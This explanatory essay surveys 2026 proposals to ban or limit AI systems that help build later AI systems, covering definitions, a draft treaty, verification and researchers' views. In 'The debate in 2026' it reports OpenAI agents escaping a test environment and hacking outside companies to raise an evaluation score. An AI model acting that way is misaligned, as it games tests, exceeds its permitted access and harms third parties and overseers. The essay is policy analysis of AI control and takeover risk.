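# Bans or graduated limits on AI systems that improve AI systems

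## What does it mean for AI to improve AI, and what limits are proposed?

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to help build better AI models, which then help build even better ones. The idea dates from the 1960s. By 2026 the leading developers, including Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), routinely used a limited form of it, with their models writing code, running experiments and tracking down faults for the next models. Many researchers at these companies fear that the process could speed up until nobody understands or controls the results.

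Proposals to restrict the use of AI to improve AI are either bans or graduated limits. A ban, or bright-line prohibition, forbids a defined activity outright. A graduated limit allows the activity up to a set amount, speed or stage, and a regulator can tighten or loosen the limit. The practical effect of either depends on how AI models are developed.

### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Its developers begin with an enormous collection of text, code and other data, which they filter for quality. In pretraining, or initial training, thousands of chips adjust the billions of numbers inside a neural network until it predicts such data well. In post-training, developers refine the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers, so that it follows instructions, writes software or reasons at length. Then they test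 it and decide who may use it. Gains in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although more computing power for pretraining still helps. This matters for anyone drafting a rule, because a company can improve a model repeatedly through post-training without starting another giant training run.

AI research and development is the work of finding better ways to do these steps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post, divides it into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, deciding what to try next). AI agents, models that can operate a computer and carry out long tasks, take part in both. In one engineering case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing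 cluster and a little text. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, and traced the crashes to a single debugging flag in about two hours. This would normally have taken two to three days.

Anthropic also tests each new model on the same task, making code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic concedes that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the results don't show how much faster real training runs.

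In a more open-ended test, the agents designed the experiments themselves. They studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and roughly $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

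Humans still mostly choose what to work on, and the evidence that AI is getting better at this is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive path, showed various models the work up to that point, and had a separate Claude judge whether the model's or the human's next step was better. Mythos Preview beat the human 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model of five months earlier. But Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the human had room to improve. On another 127 moments, when the human's next step had been strong, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

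### From data filters to self-built successors

The mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case of this development in 1965. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) retells this history and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with popularizing the term. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) quotes a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky described an AI that is given the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms".

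In 2026, however, copies of a finished model write code and run experiments, the company's staff decide what to do with the results, and this work improves a separate, later model. Salvaggio reasonably asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. If the word refers to anything, it is probably the whole company, including its models, chips and people.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that people often treat recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a yes-or-no matter when it is "a broad spectrum of activities" (quoted in Lifland, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). At one end he put things AI companies have done for years, such as using models to make the mathematical operations on their chips more efficient or to write code for filtering data. At the other end he put "full RSI", in which models build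 their successor, which builds its own successor in turn, without any human intervention or understanding. He judged that AI could not yet do this but might be able to soon, and he wanted a principled line somewhere in between.

By Anthropic's account, its staff wrote everything themselves until 2023. They then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited entire files. By mid-2026, agents were running code and delegating hours of work to other agents. The last stage on the company's timeline, "closing the loop", has no date.

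People use "recursive self-improvement" for different stretches of this range, which causes much confusion. In its June post, Anthropic reserved the term for a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and concluded that no such system existed. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) applied it to AI's growing ability to build the next generation, and wrote that this was already starting to happen across the industry. A ban based on the June definition would forbid something nobody can yet do, while one based on the September definition would shut down much of the daily work of every frontier company. The wider definition is more useful, with "full recursive self-improvement" kept for the fully autonomous case.

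Moving along the range need not speed up progress. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes delegating a task to AI from automating the task, and both from automating a whole process, speeding up progress, or recursive self-improvement. He points out that companies that reached nearly 100 percent AI-written code still needed their engineers. He expects humans to remain a bottleneck in the work between tasks, which is hard to formalize, and he welcomes this because it keeps them in control. He thinks they could lose that control with full recursive self-improvement. Lambert also accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff, meaning a very rapid rise in capability once AI does most AI research.

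### Why release is the wrong moment for a rule

A rule that takes effect when a model is publicly released comes too late to limit self-improvement. A company can use a model to develop its successors as soon as training ends, and release may come months later or never. Release is a more natural point for rules against misuse by outsiders, which can begin then. Amodei recalls that Anthropic long advocated risk assessments for commercially released models.

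A rule that applies only when a model is released would not have covered Anthropic's early use of Mythos Preview in research. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that their output with the model was about four times what it would have been without any AI. Anthropic suspects that staff overestimated the gain, but the model was already helping with research. The company unveiled Mythos about a month later and then declined to release it publicly because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

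Limits on which customers can use a model also don't restrict what the developer's own researchers do with it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted customer tiers after US officials examined the model. Holding a model back may even free computing power for the developer's research, since fewer outside users occupy the chips.

By November 2026 Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and, as a separate step, delayed the full internal deployment of one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei's proposed legislation would also treat internal use separately from release. Companies would have to assess risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block either. Outsiders can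 see little of this internal use, so he wants independent evaluators inside the companies, with roughly the access of an employee.

### The debate in 2026

In an early proposal from 2024, international scientists, including Turing Award recipients, suggested a red line under which AI should not be able to improve itself or any other AI unless people explicitly approve the work and help with it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discussed this proposal and noted that the criteria for meaningful approval remained unclear.

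Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on June 4, 2026, when Claude was already writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. The post argued that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Anthropic expected to use that option itself, but only if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one company would change who was in front but accomplish much less. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not consider this a genuine call to slow down, and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown anyway. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public a few days before the post, which probably added to doubts about its sincerity.

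The worry became more concrete on July 21, when OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the breach had forced it to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By the end of the month, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter that eventually had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the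 frontier of automated AI development".

Fortune found the letter's wording careful and slightly vague, which seems fair because the signatories asked for the means to slow down but named no limit. OpenAI could therefore endorse the letter as a company while placing the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz reproduces OpenAI's statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

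In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) listed four specific options for domestic regulation: a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones; minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety work; a cap on the capability of models that may do AI research; and a maximum level of risk, which outside assessors would judge.

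In September the research heads of the two best-known laboratories publicly described their own fears. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, devoted a section of *An Alien Mind* (2026) to pacing recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, read him as expecting it within a few years and believing that OpenAI could not handle it alone. Two days later, in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, Kahn (2026) reported the company's estimate that its agents did three days of work for every day of work by its human researchers.

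In his first essay, published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the OpenAI break-in suggested what a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults might do. He had thought little of a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argued that researchers could now learn a great deal from studying the models, and that even an extra year or two of alignment work (making models reliably act as intended) could greatly reduce the risk. The three steps of his plan were embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democracies, and, as far as possible, coordination with authoritarian governments. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the heads of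 several rival companies agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented.

The second essay, on November 30, added a mandatory wait as a speed limit, and Anthropic adopted a shorter, voluntary version. The essay also exposed the main disagreement, which is over whether to stop AI development. Amodei considers stopping both infeasible and undesirable, while Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop.

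### Kinds of limit

The limits under discussion restrict four different things: an activity, an amount, a time or an outcome.

| Limit | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | An activity | The 2024 red line, as *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* describes it: no AI improves AI without explicit human approval and assistance |
| Autonomy cap | An amount: the share of research that agents do on their own | Hypothetical: agents may lead at most a quarter of research projects |
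| Stage restriction | An activity, at certain stages only | Hypothetical: agents may write data-filtering code but may not run post-training |
| Waiting period | A time | Amodei's 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve later ones, which Lifland would lengthen |
| Compute cap | An amount: computing power for capability work | Lifland and colleagues suggest at least 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for openly published safety work, which leaves 5 percent |
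| Rate limit | An outcome: how fast measured capability rises | Amodei's "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", for companies in democracies to agree |
| Checkpoint | An activity, until someone approves it | Amodei's proposed government power to block internal training or deployment, which Lifland supports |

Two of the examples are hypothetical because none of the proposals above sets a numerical limit on AI's share of the work or targets a specific stage of training. The closest to an autonomy cap is Lifland and colleagues' third option, under which companies could use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This long waiting period would limit the capability of the AI doing research, but not its share of the work.

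What an inspector has to establish depends on what the rule restricts. A ban requires deciding whether work falls under the definition. A cap requires counting tasks or chips, and a waiting period requires agreement on when a model is finished and whether it counts as new. A rate limit comes closest to restricting what people fear, but it needs a trusted measure of capability, and a company may learn that it has broken the limit only after training the model. For this reason, Lifland and colleagues would combine two kinds of rule and have the government adjust the compute minimums as measured capability rises.

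The line between a ban and a graduated limit is less sharp than the names suggest. The 2024 red line forbids AI from improving AI "without explicit human approval and assistance". Read strictly, this requires people to take a real part in every improvement, which rules out full recursive self-improvement. Under a looser reading, a manager's signature before each training run would be enough, so the rule would work as a checkpoint rather than a ban.

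## What is the case for an outright ban?

People who call for a ban on AI improving AI may mean any of three rules. A permanent ban has no planned end. A conditional ban lasts until stated conditions are met, such as having a proven way to keep very capable AI under control. An approval-based ban forbids each project until an authority approves it.

Permanent bans have few defenders, even among people who want strong restrictions. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, supports serious efforts to restrain AI development. But he thinks never building superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) would be a serious mistake, and that some people would get around a permanent ban anyway.

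Most campaigners want a conditional ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty of this kind. The 2026 version links it to a statement, signed by tens of thousands of people in late 2025, that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks, has taken a similar position on self-improvement. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) repeated a call by the UN human rights chief for countries to press companies to limit self-improvement immediately, until research had made it safe. Brakel wrote "limit" rather than "stop", so a strict cap might satisfy him for now.

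An approval-based ban is in effect a licensing system, like the one for driving. The tests for approval matter more than the wording of the prohibition, because the authority could approve every application or refuse them all. Carlsmith favours such a system within a country. Before each potentially dangerous step, a company would submit a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is below an agreed level) to a neutral regulator, much as aircraft makers do. Amodei's position in June 2026 was already close to this. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory testing for several risks, including automated AI research. A government power to block is weaker than a licence in one respect, because work can continue until the government objects.

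### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Under their proposed treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban the training and research that would produce more capable general-purpose models, whether people or AI do the work, without making AI-led research a separate offence. This goes much further than a ban on self-improvement, but inspectors would never have to determine whether a person or an AI had the idea for an experiment.

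The training rules depend on the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses.

| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site; only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests |
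| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ operations | Banned |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Some companies had already exceeded the upper threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The ban would still allow training between the two thresholds under a licence.

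The treaty also restricts research. Scher and colleagues admit this is normally a bad idea, but they argue for it because better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a third each year. If this continued, developers could train steadily more capable models under a fixed ceiling on computing, and eventually train dangerous ones on ordinary computers. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, the network design behind current language models, which cut the computing needed by an estimated factor of seven. The treaty therefore covers research on better training methods for general-purpose models, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to monitor. Countries also could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications,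 such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

To allow compliance to be checked, countries would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities within 120 days. Inspectors would use cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic to determine whether the chips were training new models or running old ones, and could rerun a sample of the declared work. If they couldn't tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

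Research is harder to monitor, so the treaty would have inspectors monitor the researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials would interview researchers and keep track of their jobs, and whistleblowers could get asylum. If a country suspected a secret site, it could ask for an inspection within 24 hours. The treaty's executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China, would have to agree, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. That is a weakness in a treaty meant for countries that don't trust each other. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely on their own intelligence services as well. If a country kept violating the treaty, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centers.

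The treaty has no end date, but Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it. These include a field of alignment research with a record of solving problems over several years, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls against misuse.

In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research substantially, so the checks concentrate on training new ones. They warned that once AI could automate much of this research, a treaty would also have to control how people used existing models, which is more invasive and harder to check. Their judgment is now out of date. Agents are doing much of the research work at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, so a treaty would probably need those controls from the start.

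### Irreversible harm

The main argument for an outright ban has three premises. Sufficiently capable AI might kill everyone or permanently take control, and there would be no second attempt. Nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce such a system. And developers don't yet know how to make one safe. If all three are true, the only safe place to stop is well before AI becomes that capable, because a rule that keeps allowing small steps may eventually allow a catastrophic one.

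The argument does not depend on a high probability of disaster. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. In a 2023 survey, 38 percent of researchers who had published at top AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. On the second premise, Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability, but they chose to limit computing instead because nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. Häggström's comparison with driving in fog makes the same point.

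The case for a ban is open to doubt because smaller failures may give warning before an irreversible one. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that researchers are already learning a great deal from current models about what goes wrong. The OpenAI break-in in July was a warning that did limited damage. If failures grow gradually with capability, frequent testing under a graduated limit could catch them in time. Scher and colleagues, however, expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. The incidents so far can't settle this, since both sides would expect minor failures in weaker models. Even if Scher and colleagues are right, their argument supports a ban only until developers know how to build such systems safely.

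### A line that everyone can see

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) studied how opponents who don't trust each other settle on a limit. They often choose a focal point, an outcome that stands out so clearly that each side expects the other to expect it. A retreating army may make its stand at a river because that is the one line it can fall back to without the enemy expecting it to retreat further.

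Supporters of a ban can argue that rivals in AI development need a limit that each expects the others to keep. Zero stands out as a limit, while a cap of 20 percent on AI's share of research is no more natural than one of 15 or 30 percent. Rivals should therefore find it easier to agree on zero and keep to it.

Schelling's early experiments were informal, but researchers have widely replicated them, according to *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*. The clearest cases, however, are games where players only want to match each other's choice and don't care what that choice is. AI developers do care, because each might gain from being the only one to continue.

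Carlsmith's example with two countries shows when a focal point could still help. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country races ahead alone, 60 percent if your rival gets there first, and 10 percent if neither rushes. You have reason to race if your rival is racing, but if it holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which only a very valuable victory could justify. So it can be stable for both to race or for both to wait. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. A conspicuous line is valuable in such a game because each side mainly needs confidence that the other will hold back. But Carlsmith points out that a government that doesn't believe in the danger would race whatever its rival did, and the choice of line wouldn't change that.

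It is also unclear what an outright ban should prohibit. Companies have used AI for minor parts of development for years, so banning all AI assistance would outlaw ordinary tools, and any narrower ban needs a definition that may be as arbitrary as a percentage limit. A ban on new frontier models would draw a clearer line than a ban on self-improvement. This favours the approach Scher and colleagues took, although it would stop much more.

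A ban might also be harder to weaken gradually than a cap. Each small increase in a cap brings immediate profit and little visible danger, and nobody can show that the current number is the right one. A company that has won a cap of 25 percent can soon ask for 30. The first exception to a ban is easier to notice, and the ban's supporters know to oppose it.

However, the draft treaty leaves the thresholds, the exceptions, the list of approved methods and the boundary between banned and monitored research open to negotiation. Its main protection is the voting rule, which lets either the United States or China veto a change, and a cap with the same rule would be about as hard to loosen. A ban that can't be adjusted may also end entirely. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists several ways a ceiling on training could suddenly disappear: it might expire, a court might strike it down, or a rival's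 breakthrough might frighten the government into repealing it.

### Stopping and slowing as problems for inspectors

Supporters of a ban also argue that it is easier to verify than a partial limit. An inspector enforcing a limit has to measure how much of an activity is going on and for what purpose, whereas any sign of the activity violates a ban. A ban should therefore lead to fewer disputes and less cheating.

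This is convincing for chips, because an inspector can confirm that a data center is switched off much more easily than that it is doing only permitted work. Scher and colleagues would nevertheless let existing models keep running, since people benefit from them, so inspectors would still have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work. Large-scale training is fairly easy to recognize because, with 2025 methods, it needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did. But an agent redesigning a training method may look like one writing software for a customer, and inspectors enforcing a ban on self-improvement that left the chips running would have to tell the two apart.

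Research into better methods is less conspicuous than large training runs, although experiments still take many chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might slow during a pause, or automated research might speed it up. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could enforce limits on computing power for at least a few years, but he doubts it could enforce a ban on research for decades. He thinks the surveillance needed to be confident that such a ban was holding would itself be frightening.

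One advantage of a complete stop over an international licence is that nobody has to submit a project to foreign inspectors. Inspectors may need to see a project's most valuable secrets to judge whether it is safe, and each side would expect leaks. Scher and colleagues would accept this for the middle band of training runs, where companies would have to show inspectors their code and data. Carlsmith still wants an approval process, because without one a halt has no orderly way to end.

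### Stopping alone

Supporters of a halt disagree about whether a company or country should stop before its rivals do. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world must take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever others do. He mocks Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days per model, calculating that the waits would add only 84 days even if AI needed six more generations to escape human control. He wants companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness of the danger.

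The AI Futures Project, the research group Lifland writes for, proposes that the United States pause first and then negotiate, partly to show China that it is serious. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing the race, while trying to slow China down. The initial pause could therefore end because diplomacy had failed, even if nobody had learned to make AI safe.

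The obvious objection to stopping alone is that others will carry on. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that a US pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. That is enough time for a diplomatic signal but not for the years of safety work that Lifland thinks necessary. A pause might also change what rivals do. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* describes a hypothetical pause, and in the discussion its author rejects the assumption that other companies would move ahead. The challenge is fair, but a hypothetical case is not evidence of how other companies would react.

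### Amodei's objections

Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

His concern about authoritarian states is a strong objection to a halt in democracies alone. It is weaker against a treaty that also binds China, but Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign one. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding restrictions as support grows. Carlsmith also thinks people dismiss international action too quickly, noting that the Allies mobilized 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War. But he accepts that democracies could lose their lead through restraint, for example by giving other countries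 time to catch up.

A global halt could also concentrate power in whoever enforces it, which is one of Carlsmith's main worries. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a handful of people at one company could end up controlling superintelligence. They seem right about the danger of doing nothing, but that doesn't make the enforcement powers they propose safe.

### Lost benefits

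Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. For some people, the harm from a delay would be as irreversible as the disasters a ban is meant to prevent.

The draft treaty would preserve some of these benefits, since existing models would keep running and medical research could continue. Whether it is worth delaying the rest depends on how quickly a delay reduces the danger. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75 percent a year, and the risk of a civilization-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that is easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

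In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted only the interests of people now alive and found that it was usually worth delaying for a few years at most, even if the initial danger was very high. Carlsmith objects that this leaves out future generations. On either view, a ban with very strict conditions for lifting it could stay in force after further delay had begun to do more harm than good.

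### Losing AI's help with safety

Researchers hope to use AI to do alignment research itself, and Carlsmith considers this important because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow.

A ban on training more capable models would still let researchers study and use existing ones, but they would lose the help of stronger models. Scher and colleagues don't want to depend on that help, because a model capable enough to solve the safety problem may be too dangerous to trust, while a safe one may be too weak to solve it. They concede that the approach might work if the field were much more cautious than it is now, but consider it an irresponsible gamble. Carlsmith would use a pause of a few years mainly for automated safety research, with enough computing power reserved for it. That seems the better use of the time if a ban can't last for decades. But regulators would then have to let AI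 improve AI safety while stopping it from improving capabilities, even though the same experiment can do both.

### Rapid catch-up

A halt might only postpone progress, because it could create an overhang, a gap between what developers are allowed to do and what they could quickly do if the limit disappeared. During a pause they might accumulate chips, money and ideas, then pass quickly through the most dangerous levels of capability once it ended. Holden Karnofsky warned in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that progress could be much faster after a temporary ban than without one, and the international race more intense, if the ban stopped large training runs but allowed better algorithms, further training of existing models and more chips.

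AI Impacts, writing when GPT-4 was a leading model, argued that developers would catch up rapidly only if they escaped the limit suddenly and could return to where they would have been without it. If progress merely resumes at its old rate, a two-year pause delays everything by two years and leaves no overhang. AI Impacts expected a partial catch-up, because more computing brings progress quickly but developers also learn from each training run how to do the next, larger one. During a pause, they would also lose some of the revenue, investment and talent that new models attract.

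The draft treaty addresses much of Karnofsky's warning, since it restricts research, further training and chip design as well as large training runs, and lets the council limit chip production. The warning applies more to a narrower ban on AI-led research alone, because people could go on collecting ideas and chips, and a large workforce of agents could try out the ideas at once when the ban ended. This makes catch-up after a ban a more serious worry in 2026 than it was when GPT-4 was new. AI Impacts recommends deciding in advance what will follow a ceiling, and suggests raising it gradually or replacing it with safety audits of training runs. A conditional ban that ended in either of these ways would become a graduated limit or a licence.

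## Can self-improvement be defined precisely enough to ban?

A ban on self-improvement has to define what it forbids, and the phrase "recursive self-improvement" doesn't do that on its own. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic held in June 2026 that nobody had achieved it yet, while OpenAI, which was using AI in much the same way, saw "early signs" of it in current systems. If a law banned recursive self-improvement without defining it, OpenAI might have admitted to an offence that Anthropic could deny. Legislators in California already face this problem, because their bill AB 1 would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*).

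### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as "do not drive faster than 50 kilometres an hour", specifies in advance what is prohibited. A standard, such as "do not drive at an unreasonable speed", leaves a court to decide afterwards what was unreasonable. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules usually take more work to create, because legislators have to determine beforehand which conduct is harmful, while standards take more work to use, because people have to work out what the standard requires before they act, and a court has to work it out again later.

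Legislators do the work of writing a rule once, but a standard has to be interpreted in every case. A rule therefore takes less work overall when the acts it governs are common and alike, and a standard takes less when they are rare or varied. People are also more likely to comply with a rule, provided they can easily find out whether it covers what they plan to do.

AI agents at a frontier company make small changes to code all day, too many for a lawyer to consider each one, which favours a rule. Large training runs are few and differ from one another, so a regulator could judge each one under a standard. But with a standard in Kaplow's sense, an adjudicator decides what was permitted only after someone has acted, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. An approval system avoids this by having the regulator apply the standard before the work starts.

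A rule can prohibit harmless acts and still miss dangerous ones. For example, a rule against using AI-written code to train frontier models would stop an agent from correcting a typo, but a researcher could still code by hand a new training method that an AI had devised. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that one bill overreaches because AI already in use has the traits the bill's sponsors want to ban.

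A standard such as "no dangerous self-improvement" could in principle avoid both errors, but a cautious company might stop harmless work because it could not predict how a court would rule, while a bolder one might interpret "dangerous" in its own favour. Either company would also know far more than the court about its own models and the cost of compliance.

Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how precise a law is from when its content is decided. Legislators can write a rule with as many distinctions and exceptions as a court would draw, so the mistakes of a crude rule are partly a reason to write a more detailed one. But a detailed rule takes more work to write and goes out of date when methods change.

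### What AI researchers think of red lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers asked about red lines, defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed. Some interviewees also gave their view of the 2024 red line on self-improvement.

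The researchers were divided on whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems with specification, enforcement and timing.

An abstract threshold such as "autonomous self-improvement" is hard to measure, while a measurable one, such as a benchmark score, may have little to do with the danger. One interviewee, who worked on forecasting, thought that making a red line more concrete also weakens its connection to the danger of runaway progress. This is a serious objection to any precise ban, but the problem is probably due to what we don't yet know about the risk, and not inherent in writing precise rules. A blood-alcohol limit is very concrete and still tracks the danger well because researchers have studied a great many crashes, whereas nobody has comparable data on runaway AI.

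The interviewees also looked for quite different signs of a rapid acceleration, each of which would make a different red line. One suggested a model that could write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, and another suggested an agent that could complete a 40-hour task. Others proposed a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity, or the point at which people no longer understood how a model worked.

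A researcher at a frontier company expected that getting people to verify they were following the rules would be "a nightmare". The loose definition of self-improvement makes this harder. One comment was that any AI includes "some intelligence and a compiler optimization". A compiler translates human-written code into machine instructions, and it routinely rewrites the code to run faster. If that counts as AI improving AI, a ban would cover a practice that is decades old. Some interviewees thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.

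A red line is hard to time because it blocks useful work if drawn too early and is useless if drawn too late. One researcher at a frontier company expected AI to reach the near-term thresholds without much happening, which would make any line fixed earlier look "pretty silly". Later events give this some support. A regulator in 2024 might well have drawn a line at AI writing most of a frontier company's code, and Anthropic passed that point by mid-2026 while people still chose most of the research.

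A former frontier-company researcher gave the best defence of red lines, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This is close to the usual case for rules, that they are crude but hard to dispute.

Almost all the interviewees favoured transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company had automated its research, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. Reporting rules still need a definition, since a company has to know what to report. But a mistake in the definition matters less than it would in a ban, because a definition that is too broad wastes staff time instead of stopping the work.

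Field and colleagues can't show how common these views are. They invited 182 people, many through personal recommendations, and those who accepted were probably unusually interested in the subject. The interviews also came before the rapid progress of 2026. But whether the difficulties the researchers described are real doesn't depend on how many of them raised each one.

### How much research a broad definition would catch

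*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to mid-2026 by what the AI improves.

| What the AI improves | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use | 393 | A model criticizes and revises its own translation |
| Itself, through training | 340 | A model trains on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer |
| The way it judges quality | 318 | A model learns to grade each step of an argument |
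| AI research | 139 | An agent proposes and runs experiments |
| None of these: theory, limits and safety | 60 | A proof about when self-training breaks down |

A ban on any AI that helps to produce a better version of itself or of its output would cover the first four groups, which make up 95 percent of the papers. These include studies of database queries, summaries of medical records and robots' social behaviour. A ban on automating AI research alone would cover 11 percent, but it would miss models that write and grade their own training data, which is self-improvement in a more literal sense.

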